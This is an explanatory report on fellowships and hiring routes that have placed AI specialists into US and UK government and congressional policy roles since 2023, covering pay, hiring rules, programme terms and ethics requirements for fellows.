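# Talent pipelines into government AI policy roles since 2023

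## Why governments recruit AI specialists through special routes

A talent pipeline is an organised route that recruits specialists, trains them and places them in government jobs. Since 2023 charities, companies and governments have built several for people who understand artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in Washington and London. Many of these people arrive on a fellowship, a fixed-term post in a government office or think tank. An outside organisation usually funds the post, while the office where the fellow works, the host office, directs the work. Others take staff jobs, mainly at the two bodies that the British and American governments founded in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. Each was first called the "AI Safety Institute". The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the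 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. To avoid confusion, this report calls them "the UK institute" and "the US institute".

### What the jobs involve

In Congress, an aide who covers AI researches the technology, drafts bill text, prepares the member for hearings and looks for allies in other offices. In a federal agency, the work leans more towards briefing senior officials and getting several departments to agree on a document. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* described the posts to applicants in roughly these terms in 2022. (Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.) A British official who advises a minister does similar work. Technical staff at the two institutes test models by measuring what they can do and trying to make them misbehave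 before somebody else does. Standards work is slower and produces agreed ways of measuring, say, an AI system's reliability, which companies and regulators can adopt later.

These jobs can matter even at a junior level. Members of Congress and senior officials have little time to learn a technical subject and often defer to staff they trust, as 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* points out. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, encourages people to take this path, so it has a stake in the claim, but few people who have worked in a legislature would dispute it.

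Building software for government is a different occupation from advising on AI policy. The US Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows bring in engineers to improve government websites, data and internal systems, and the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, recruits technologists for similar work. Official figures often combine the two occupations, so they don't show how many people in Washington can advise on an AI bill. After President Biden ordered a federal "AI talent surge" in October 2023, the progress report *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* counted more than 150 people in "AI and AI-enabling roles", a category broad enough to include data engineers who do no policy work. Tech Force had hired about 200 technologists by June 2026 and planned to emphasize cybersecurity and software development, according to *Critical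 Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy.

### Why ordinary hiring falls short

Pay is the most familiar obstacle. In 2025, pay was capped at $195,200 on the General Schedule, which covers most federal staff, and at $250,600 for the most senior officials. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Yusuf Mahmood, 2026) compares these caps with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry. Agencies can add bonuses, but total pay still cannot exceed the higher cap. Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and is arguing for more money for technical hiring. His comparison is about right for an engineer who tests models, since the institutes and the AI companies want to hire the same people, but it is less apt for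 a lawyer who drafts bills.

The law caps federal pay but allows exceptions. OPM can approve "critical position pay" of up to $253,100 in 2026, and the president can approve more. In June 2026 President Trump did so for the first time, allowing basic pay of up to $400,000 in as many as 400 posts. Those posts are for people working on investments in critical minerals and other supply chains, so AI policy staff don't benefit. Britain has gone further for AI by exempting the UK institute from the usual civil service pay limits.

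Specialists who leave an AI company for a federal job give up more than salary. Conflict-of-interest rules generally require them to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which for an early employee may be worth many years of salary. Tech Force partly avoids this problem by letting recruits from industry take leave from their employer, become full-time government employees and keep their deferred compensation while they serve.

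Federal hiring is also slow. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, gives the average time to fill federal jobs of all kinds as 87 days, against an official target of 80. Posts involving defence, intelligence or the White House usually also require a security clearance, which takes from a few months to more than a year, according to 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape*. Agencies can move faster on technical AI roles because OPM has given them "direct-hire authority" until 2028, which lets them skip most of the ranking and selection rules. Mahmood concedes that this helps an agency choose among applicants more than it helps to attract them.

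Eligibility rules shrink the pool further. Most US federal roles require citizenship, and many AI researchers came to the country as foreign students. Congressional offices can hire permanent residents, but some prefer not to, and non-citizens have trouble getting a security clearance for sensitive work. Party affiliation also limits hiring, because jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan and a past donation to one party can rule out work with the other. Britain opens most civil service posts to Commonwealth and Irish citizens but reserves some sensitive ones for UK nationals, and applicants normally need several years of UK residence to pass security vetting.

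The last obstacle, technical people's lack of policy experience, gets less attention than the others but better explains why fellowships exist. Plenty of technical people seem willing to serve. Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though submitting one takes little effort. Yet *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government at under 1%. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, a Washington nonprofit that trains and places fellows in AI and biotechnology policy, saw one cause at first hand. While recruiting for a think tank in 2019, he met people with excellent technical knowledge but no policy experience, and found them too risky to hire. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said it was often easier to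 take policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

A fellowship lowers that risk for the employer, who gets a trained person for a year at little or no cost. It does not close the pay gap, and Zwetsloot did not want it to, because he said a fellowship that paid too well would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

### How Congress lost its technical staff

Congress tried to address this problem in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied new technologies and their likely effects for congressional committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the agency produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers, using many outside contractors and a permanent staff that Congress capped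 at 143 for the agency's last decade. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, the year Congress ended its funding in a drive to shrink government. The office closed on 30 September, the date given in Warren Leary's *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (1995).

Critics had complained that reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came too slowly for the legislative calendar, that some were biased, and above all that other bodies could do the same work. Those bodies then shrank too. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, documented the cuts in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023). Between 1994 and 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost nearly 35% of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service lost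 more than 27%. The staff of the House science committee fell by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016. Only 2% of congressional staff hold a PhD.

Kornberg and Kinsella give the example of a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras along the border, which cost Congress nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 and never worked properly. There were signs of trouble by 2007, but Congress appears to have relied on assurances from Boeing, the contractor. Congress could now come to depend on AI companies in a similar way. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes company-sponsored briefings taking the place of independent advice. The stakes have risen since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* concludes that Congress must now write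 its laws in more detail, which takes more technical knowledge.

OTA's admirers tend to overstate how much its loss explains this. Most of the staffing figures stop in 2015 or 2016, and GAO has since built a technology team that grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. OTA also deliberately avoided recommending policies. A revived office could help a committee understand frontier AI, but a senator who needs a clause rewritten by the next morning would still want someone nearby who can do it, which is closer to what a fellow provides.

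Congress could fix much of this itself. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to restart the office, but the final spending act left the money out. An equivalent today would cost close to $100 million a year, according to one estimate in Transformer, which is a tiny share of the federal budget. But voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue otherwise.

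### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months every legislator needed a position on AI, which had been a specialist subject. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* dates the surge of interest in regulation and the wider discussion of catastrophic risks to this period. Senators also knew they had failed to legislate on social media. From September to December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" where company heads, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates briefed senators.

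Governments also created AI jobs in the autumn of 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October gave agencies a long list of AI tasks and directed them to hire people to do them. Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. The American and British governments both announced their institutes that week. Britain built its institute out of a taskforce it had set up earlier in the year, and the United States put its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. To test frontier models, a government needs people who know how, and in 2023 nearly all of them worked for companies or universities.

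The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in congressional offices through policy fellowships since 1973, and the nonprofit TechCongress began doing the same for technologists in the 2010s.

The AI fellowships also began before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had already found placements for all 15 finalists in its first round, and Horizon grew out of that programme. The fellowships were a small experiment until the events of 2023 led offices to start asking for them.

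### Why backers pay for people

One reason for a donor worried about AI to fund people rather than research into better laws is that policy proposals go out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours makes this argument with an analogy from drug policy. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, aimed mainly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising until 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main threat. The risks from AI may shift in the same way, so a rule that looks obvious now may miss the danger that matters in five years. An official who understands the subject can update their advice as the risks change.

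The other argument for special routes is timing. Political attention comes in short bursts, or "policy windows". Congress, for example, passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Someone who starts learning the subject when the window opens is probably too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a more general case for preparing early. Its concern is a period in which AI speeds up its own development, so that changes expected over decades arrive in a few years or less. Since nobody can foresee every problem such a period would bring, the paper favours measures that improve decisions across many areas, alongside specific steps that look sound in most futures.

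Funders see the fellowship year mainly as a route into government careers. Open Philanthropy told prospective applicants to its first round that much of the value came from moving fellows into careers that include time in the US government. Whether the approach works therefore depends on what fellows do afterwards. One test is conversion, meaning that the host office or another government body hires the fellow as regular staff. Another is retention, the share of former fellows still working in policy or government, which programmes define in different ways. The counterfactual is harder to establish, including whether the same person would have entered government without the programme.

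This reasoning also has a weakness, because technical knowledge goes out of date. Somebody who left an AI laboratory in 2023 has missed a great deal. The skills that last are probably learning quickly and knowing whom to ask. Zwetsloot himself does not regard fellowships as a lasting fix, because he thinks government needs permanent, in-house expertise.

The main routes differ mostly in who pays. The Horizon terms below are for its 2027 round and come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The TechCongress terms come from an older profile in The Fulcrum. TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by the end of 2025, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

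| Route | Employer or host | Who pays | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Agency, congressional office or think tank hosts | Horizon | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others; renewable |
| TechCongress | Congressional office hosts | TechCongress | 1 year |
| AAAS fellowship | Congressional office or agency hosts | Scientific societies (Congress) or the agency | 1 year; agency posts renewable |
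| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | University or nonprofit lends, agency hosts | The two can share the cost | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 |
| US Tech Force (mainly software and cybersecurity) | Federal agency employs | The agency | 1 to 2 years |
| Staff post at the US institute | US Department of Commerce employs | US government | Permanent or fixed-term |
| Staff post at the UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employs | UK government | Permanent or fixed-term |

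## How a fellowship moves a specialist into a policy job

The Horizon Fellowship takes people who know a technology but may never have worked in policy, trains them and pays them to work in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Horizon has placed fellows since 2022. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 and was preparing its largest cohort, of 35, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The advert also gives a total of more than 100, which seems to include the new cohort. Cohorts have more than doubled in size since the launch, and Horizon names its own staff capacity as the biggest limit on further growth. Horizon has a reason to emphasize staffing needs in a job advert, but the claim does suggest that it has enough applicants and enough offices willing to take them.

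Applications for Horizon's 2026 cohort closed on 28 August 2025, and Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November. It scheduled training for January to March 2026 and matching with host offices for April and May. Most fellows were due to start work in Washington that summer, about ten months after applying.

### Who gets in

The call for that cohort, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, asked for knowledge of a technology but required no policy experience. Applicants could show their knowledge through a job, coursework, research, policy writing or "deep self-study". Former fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists, so "specialist" is a loose term here. A lawyer who has spent two years reading about chip export controls may be more useful to a congressional committee than a machine-learning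 engineer, but only the engineer could help test a frontier model.

Rutgers told its students that applicants also need the right to work in the United States and must be willing to live in the Washington area. The call for the 2025 cohort, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, listed green card holders alongside citizens. But host offices can be stricter than Horizon, so a green card holder will usually do better aiming for a think tank or congressional office than a federal agency.

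Each applicant picks a track: executive branch, Congress or think tank. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks. For 2027, Horizon has added a senior level for people with about twelve or more years' experience, including extensive leadership experience. According to the call that Binghamton University circulated, these senior fellows are expected to run areas of work and advise senior decision-makers. Whether they do will depend on whether host offices are willing to give that much responsibility to someone in a temporary post.

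Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews and a short paid work test. The 2027 call adds reference checks. The work test is probably the most informative part, because much of a policy job is writing short, accurate documents to a deadline, and a CV from an AI laboratory gives little evidence of whether someone can do that.

### Training and the search for a host

The ten-week training is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practise skills such as writing policy memos. The 2026 course also covered the main policy debates on AI and biosecurity. It ended with a weekend in Washington, where fellows met dozens of people who work on technology policy.

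Horizon mostly teaches policy to people who know the technology, although Zwetsloot, its co-founder, has said that it is often easier to teach the technology to people who know policy. In ten part-time weeks, a newcomer can learn what a memo looks like and which committee handles which subject, but fellows have to pick up most of their political judgement in the host office. The contacts they make during the training may matter more than the curriculum, since fellows start looking for a host straight afterwards.

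Horizon fellows choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Each host then decides whether to make an offer, and most fellows get several. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment.

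In its 2026 call Horizon reported that every fellow had found a placement, and a year later it put the rate at "nearly 100%". That is a good record, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the host doesn't pay the fellow's salary and a place at a think tank counts as much as one in a Senate committee. The rate also excludes applicants Horizon rejected. Founders Pledge interviewed fellows and other people in Washington policy circles, and all of them vouched for Horizon's ability to secure good placements, though several owed their own posts to it.

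Horizon pays a fellow's salary and benefits, while the host supervises and directs all of the fellow's work. Horizon therefore influences who enters the office and what they have learned beforehand, but under the fellowship's terms it has no say over which bill or briefing they work on.

### Pay and length of stay

Horizon raised pay between the two rounds by 15% for ordinary fellows and 4% for junior ones. The figures below are annual rates, so a junior fellow who serves a single six-month term receives half the amount shown.

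| Level | Typical experience (2027 round) | 2026 cohort | 2027 cohort | Where they can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $75,000 | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $113,000 | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | Not offered | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Fellows in the 2026 cohort also received $15,000 towards health care. The 2027 terms replace this with a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. In both rounds Horizon offered $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

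An ordinary fellow's salary is still well under the pay cap for most federal staff, which fits Zwetsloot's concern about paying fellows too much. The new senior level comes close to that cap, but somebody with twelve years in the technology industry would probably still take a large pay cut.

A fellow can renew once, for a maximum of two years. The second year matters because the first gives a newcomer only enough time to learn the job and perhaps see one piece of work through. A fellow who joined a congressional office in the summer of 2026, for example, had about half a year before that Congress ended, when every bill that had not passed would lapse.

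### Getting a permanent job

The fellowship does not come with a job at the end. Horizon offers fellows advice from experienced policy staff and professional career coaches, and access to a network of more than 100 current and former fellows. It also runs a headhunting service. According to the 2027 call, over 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

A host that wants to keep its fellow must have a vacancy and the money to fill it. In a federal agency, the fellow must also go through the slow ordinary hiring process, unless the agency can use one of the exceptions for technical staff. The year in the office makes the fellow a much stronger candidate, because the people doing the hiring have seen their work, but it does not shorten the process or raise the salary. Think tanks can usually decide faster, which is one reason to ask where former fellows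 have gone and not only whether they stayed in "policy".

### A faster route for experienced people

Under Horizon's ordinary calendar, someone who missed the August 2025 deadline by a week had to wait for the next one and could not start until the summer of 2027. That is a long delay in a field where the most capable models change every few months.

In mid-2026 Horizon launched a quicker programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. The White House had just issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and an accompanying national security memorandum, which together gave several agencies new work, such as measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, some of the offices responsible had at most a handful of staff working on AI, so one more expert could noticeably expand what they could do.

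The Rapid Response Fellowship differs from the ordinary one in almost every respect. It recruits people who can be useful from the first day and encourages people with government experience to apply. It places fellows only in the executive branch and accepts only US citizens. Applications closed on 22 July 2026, with placements to begin as soon as possible. Salaries are also much higher. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists $170,000 to $200,000 or more for people with roughly two to six years of experience, and a starting salary of $250,000 for senior fellows.

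Those salaries are hard to reconcile with Zwetsloot's view of fellowship pay. The senior salaries start at about the 2025 pay cap for the most senior federal officials, so a senior Rapid Response fellow who later took a staff job would almost certainly earn less. Horizon may reasonably think this doesn't matter. The programme exists to fill urgent gaps, and a security expert who spends one useful year at an agency before returning to industry has filled one. But the programme should then be judged on what fellows do during the placement, and it would not count against it if few of them became regular staff.

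Security clearances limit how quickly the government can respond. Horizon told readers that the next six months might be among the best and most important times to join the government. But the executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in deciding which models need special handling, and the clearance the NSA generally requires can take a year or more. People who already hold a clearance can move quickly, while others are more likely to start early where some of the work is unclassified, as at the Department of Energy, the US institute and parts of the Treasury. Horizon also runs a separate fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science.

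### Help for people who are not fellows

In April 2025 Horizon launched the Career Accelerator for the many people who want to work on AI policy but don't need a year's salary from Horizon, or can't get it. The part-time remote programme helps participants find their own internships, jobs, fellowships or graduate courses. The current round runs from September 2026 to May 2027. Each participant gets a mentor who works in policy, career advice from Horizon's staff, coaching on applications and introductions to hiring managers. An optional training course takes up to about five hours a week for the first four to six weeks, after which the programme takes most participants less than two hours a week.

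Participants can also apply for a grant of up to $100,000. It can cover unpaid or badly paid policy roles, courses and conferences, and the cost of moving to Washington for a particular opportunity, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Applicants don't need to already have an offer. The grant helps because many internships in Washington pay little, and a mid-career engineer with a mortgage can't easily spend six months on one.

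Few participants receive close to the $100,000 maximum. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants combined, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants. Another advert from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, mentions 15 approved grants. If both figures refer to the same grants, the average was about $27,000, and roughly three in four participants received nothing. Horizon plans to take 100 to 150 or more people and give out over $1 million each year.

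The lightest of these programmes is a three-day workshop in Washington that Horizon runs with the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank. The organisers pay for travel and accommodation. Participants meet officials, congressional staff and think tank researchers, hear about open jobs and discuss subjects such as export controls and the effect of AI on employment. The 2025 workshop had 42 participants. Some now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office, the US institute and the House committee on China, according to a Harvard notice to students and alumni, *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026).

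Nearly 90% of the workshop's participants reported being more excited about a policy career afterwards. This is weak evidence that the workshop changed anyone's path, because people who give up three days to learn about policy careers are already considering one. The workshop may work better as a quick way for participants and organisers to find out who is suited to the work. Many past participants have gone on to other Horizon and FAI programmes, including the Horizon Fellowship.

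Around the end of 2025 Horizon also launched an AI Policy Leadership Network. Horizon maintains a careers website, emergingtechpolicy.org, which has had more than 150,000 users, and says it has supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting. It credits this support with "many dozens" of job moves, which is a more useful figure because the other two show only how many people Horizon reaches.

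### Fellowships that lead to a think tank

Some fellowships don't place anyone in a government office. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a programme for fellows and senior fellows, who work on policy research. Their backgrounds are as varied as those of Horizon's fellows. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists an Air Force veteran with a law degree, and a bioengineer who has worked on heart disease and on detecting financial crime. RAND, a large research organisation with close ties to the US government, runs a similar technology and security policy fellowship, whose fellows join RAND and do their research there.

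GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the main British example, although it began at Yale in 2016. Its seasonal fellows spend about three months on a research project under an expert supervisor. In 2026 it ran a summer round in Washington, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) notes that some fellows extended earlier work while others started on a subject new to them. Former participants have taken jobs at Washington think tanks. In November 2026 GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in the city and launched two programmes to train people for US AI policy. It hopes to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens.

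Each AI fellow at the Federation of American Scientists develops an idea into a proposal that the government could adopt. The federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) gives examples such as better ways to evaluate frontier models before agencies use them. This fellowship mainly produces detailed policy proposals, whereas Horizon's mainly produces people who can respond to whatever work comes up each week.

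Research fellowships require no security clearance, can take people whom a federal agency could not hire, and let a fellow spend three months on one question without interruption. However, a researcher at a think tank has to persuade somebody in government to read the paper, while a fellow in a committee office can walk down the corridor and explain the point. A short research post may still be the better first step for a scientist who has never written about policy, since it produces published work to show a later employer.

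FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship stands out because it specifically recruits conservatives. Congressional hiring is so partisan that this can supply Republican offices with people they will trust from the start. The fellowship appears to offer training and contacts, but not a salaried year in government.

A fellow on Horizon's think tank track serves the think tank's agenda, just as a fellow in a senator's office serves the senator's. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which has hosted Horizon fellows, also argues for particular policies. Its *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) reported that it launched a sister organisation, FAI Action, in March 2026 to advance energy and AI policy.

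### How an agency can borrow someone it does not pay

A federal agency needs a legal basis for letting someone on another organisation's payroll do government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides one. Congress wrote it mainly so that federal, state and local governments could lend each other staff, but it also covers universities and some other organisations.

The Act lets an agency borrow people from state and local governments, including Indian tribes; universities; federally funded research centres; and certain nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency certifies that the nonprofit meets this test. The regulations in the eCFR require the nonprofit to submit its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof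 of tax status, and a nonprofit that is refused can ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to reconsider. RAND has a simpler path because it runs several federally funded research centres, which do not need certification.

The list does not include private companies, so an AI company cannot use the Act to lend an engineer to the US institute. The US Tech Force, which recruits from companies, has to rely on other powers.

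Under the law, as set out in Counsel Stack's *Assignments of employees from State or local governments*, an agency can take on a borrowed person in two ways. It can appoint them as temporary staff for the agreed period, without the usual competition for federal jobs, or it can treat them as "on detail", which means they remain the lender's employee. Either way, the assignment can last up to two years, or four if the head of the agency extends it.

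The lending employer pays the salary of someone on detail. The agency owes the person money only if that salary is lower than the federal rate for the same duties, and then only the difference. If a university pays a researcher $110,000 and the federal rate is $140,000, the agency owes the researcher $30,000. If a nonprofit pays its employee $200,000 for the same work, the agency owes nothing, and this part of the U.S. Code does not require the nonprofit to cut the salary to the federal level. An agency can therefore get help from someone it could not afford to hire. The agency and the employer can also agree to share the cost.

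A person on detail must follow the ethics rules even if someone else pays their salary. The law treats them as an employee of the agency under the main criminal statutes on conflicts of interest. One of these bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer, so a professor on loan could not help decide on a grant to their own university. Others restrict what officials may do for outside interests after they leave, and punish them for disclosing trade secrets. The rules on financial disclosure, government contracts and political activity also apply.

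In practice, much depends on the agency's paperwork. The Interior Department's *Personnel Bulletin 21-05 IPA Mobility Program Crosswalk and Checklist* requires the personnel office to tell the ethics office that someone is coming, so that the ethics office can decide whether they must file a financial disclosure report and can register them for ethics training. There is little central oversight. The GSA, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, tells its staff that agencies do not have to send their loan agreements to OPM. The lack of central reporting makes it hard for outsiders to count the AI specialists on loan to agencies.

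The Act does little to keep people in government. A federal employee on assignment to a university must agree to work in the civil service afterward for as long as the assignment lasted, or repay its expenses other than salary. The Act places no such requirement on a specialist who comes in from outside. An appointment under the Act also ends with the assignment, so a specialist who wants to stay has to find a permanent federal job by another route.

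Press reports that the Act also covers Capitol Hill are only partly right. The U.S. Code's definition of a "federal agency" includes the Congressional Budget Office, the Library of Congress (which houses the Congressional Research Service), and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment, but it does not mention members' offices or committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal staff has little in common with a library or a budget office. The Act therefore leaves out the offices that matter most to a fellow who wants to help draft an AI bill, and fellows in those offices work under House and Senate rules instead.

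## What AI specialists do in congressional offices

A member of Congress who takes on a fellow gets a year of skilled work without paying for it. Both chambers would normally forbid a gift of that size. The House bans "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements an office's public budget, and in 1977 its ethics committee ruled that the ban also covers donated labour. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellows paid by somebody else, provided that the programme mainly educates the fellow and gives no undue advantage to special interests.

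A fellow's sponsor must be independent of the office and willing to confirm the sponsorship in writing. Members may pick their own fellows, but neither they nor their staff may raise money for a programme that places people in their office. Fellows follow the same rules as House staff on gifts and speaking fees, and they may not represent anyone before a federal agency. The House Ethics Committee told members in a 1990 letter that fellows may not carry a business card that suggests the House employs them.

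The most important restriction is that an office should not give a fellow any duty that would benefit the sponsor or the fellow's employer, directly or indirectly, apart from what the fellow learns. The manual gives the example of a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her while she spends a year with the House Science Committee. The committee may take her on as long as she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. The rule is much harder to apply to a nonprofit whose donors worry about AI in general than to a drug company, and critics and fellowship programmes disagree about what it requires.

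The Senate applies a similar test, and the supervising senator decides whether a programme passes it, according to Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021). The Senate also requires more paperwork. Under Rule 41 (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*), anyone from outside government who works full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If someone paid by an outside source stays longer than four weeks, the supervisor must also file a report when they arrive, every quarter, and when they leave. Each report must include the name of the fellow's funder and the amount paid.

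The House requires no such reports, so outsiders cannot easily count its fellows or find out who pays them. Senate offices have often ignored their own rule. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that sponsors congressional fellows itself, checked the Senate's files against a directory of AAAS fellows from 2008 to 2018. Only 30% of fellows in the 230 Senate placements had submitted both required forms, according to POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. The data predate Horizon, and offices may have become more careful since.

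The formal purpose of a fellowship is to teach the fellow. Khan, who manages programmes and outreach at TechCongress, describes the year as "a master's in Congress" in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Offices take fellows because they need the help. The two aims rarely conflict, since fellows learn the job by doing it, but an office that treated a fellow purely as free staff would break the rule that lets the fellow work there.

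### Who gets placed, and where

TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015. Applications for its 2027 fellowship closed on 25 June 2026. Applicants write essays and a policy memo, and those who advance go through rounds of interviews and a reference check. The 2026 fellows began in January with an orientation. According to TechCongress, the first week introduced them to Capitol Hill and the second covered their specific jobs in their offices.

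Other programmes follow similar steps. Dr Chen, a computer science researcher at the University of Texas at San Antonio, completed a two-week orientation and then a round of interviews before joining the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat (Wood, 2025). Chen plans to return to her university and develop new courses, so taking a government job afterwards is the wrong measure of success for someone like her.

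TechCongress has broadened its definition of "technical". At first it looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering. As technology policy spread into housing and health care, it began to take journalists, geneticists and economists, and offices were eager for them, according to Khan. The focus areas for 2027 are climate and energy, government innovation, and science and research. None of these is specifically AI policy, so a count of TechCongress fellows overstates the number of AI specialists.

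TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes what each of the 15 fellows of 2026 works on, and nine of the descriptions mention AI. A tenth fellow works on semiconductors and export controls, which in practice is largely about AI chips. The table compares the 2026 cohort with the previous one, using TechCongress' 2025 list.

| TechCongress fellows | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 | 15 |
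| House | 9 | 10 |
| Senate | 5 | 5 |
| Democratic offices | 7 | 8 |
| Republican offices | 7 | 6 |
| Party not stated | 0 | 1 |
| Portfolio mentions AI | 8 | 9 |

Horizon, by contrast, had placed more fellows in Republican congressional offices (nine) than in Democratic ones (six), according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an undated article that appears to come from autumn 2025. It is unclear whether that count includes committee staff. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and may also have had a greater shortage of technical staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) told Transformer that the lack of technical talent was especially severe on the right.

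AAAS has placed scientists in Congress for half a century, mostly through more than 30 scientific societies and other organisations that choose and pay their own fellows. AAAS helps those fellows find an office. In 2023 it recruited six scientists within weeks for a "rapid response" AI cohort in Congress, partly with money from technology companies. It does not appear to have repeated the cohort, although AI specialists can still apply for its regular fellowships. Horizon's 2026 rapid programme places people only in the executive branch, so Congress may now have no quick way to bring in AI specialists.

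### What fellows work on

In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson warns that no two fellows have similar experiences. She spent 2025 with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, covering AI, social media and telecommunications. A fellow's work depends on the chamber, whether they work for a committee or in a member's personal office, and how much freedom the member, chief of staff and legislative director allow. Writing legislation, which many applicants probably imagine as the core of the job, is the main task for only some fellows.

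The 2026 placements vary widely in scope. Alexander Koch, an engineer with experience in machine learning, handles export controls and semiconductor policy for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Stephen Duraiswamy, a cybersecurity specialist in the office of Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, covers space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. Like most aides in personal offices, he has to know a little about many subjects rather than specialize as Koch can.

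Some fellows also do technical work for their offices. Evan Straka advises Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on AI and the future of work, and helps develop AI tools that the senator's staff can use for research. A fellow with the House Appropriations Committee helps it keep better track of its proceedings. This work may save staff a lot of time, but it does little to help Congress regulate AI.

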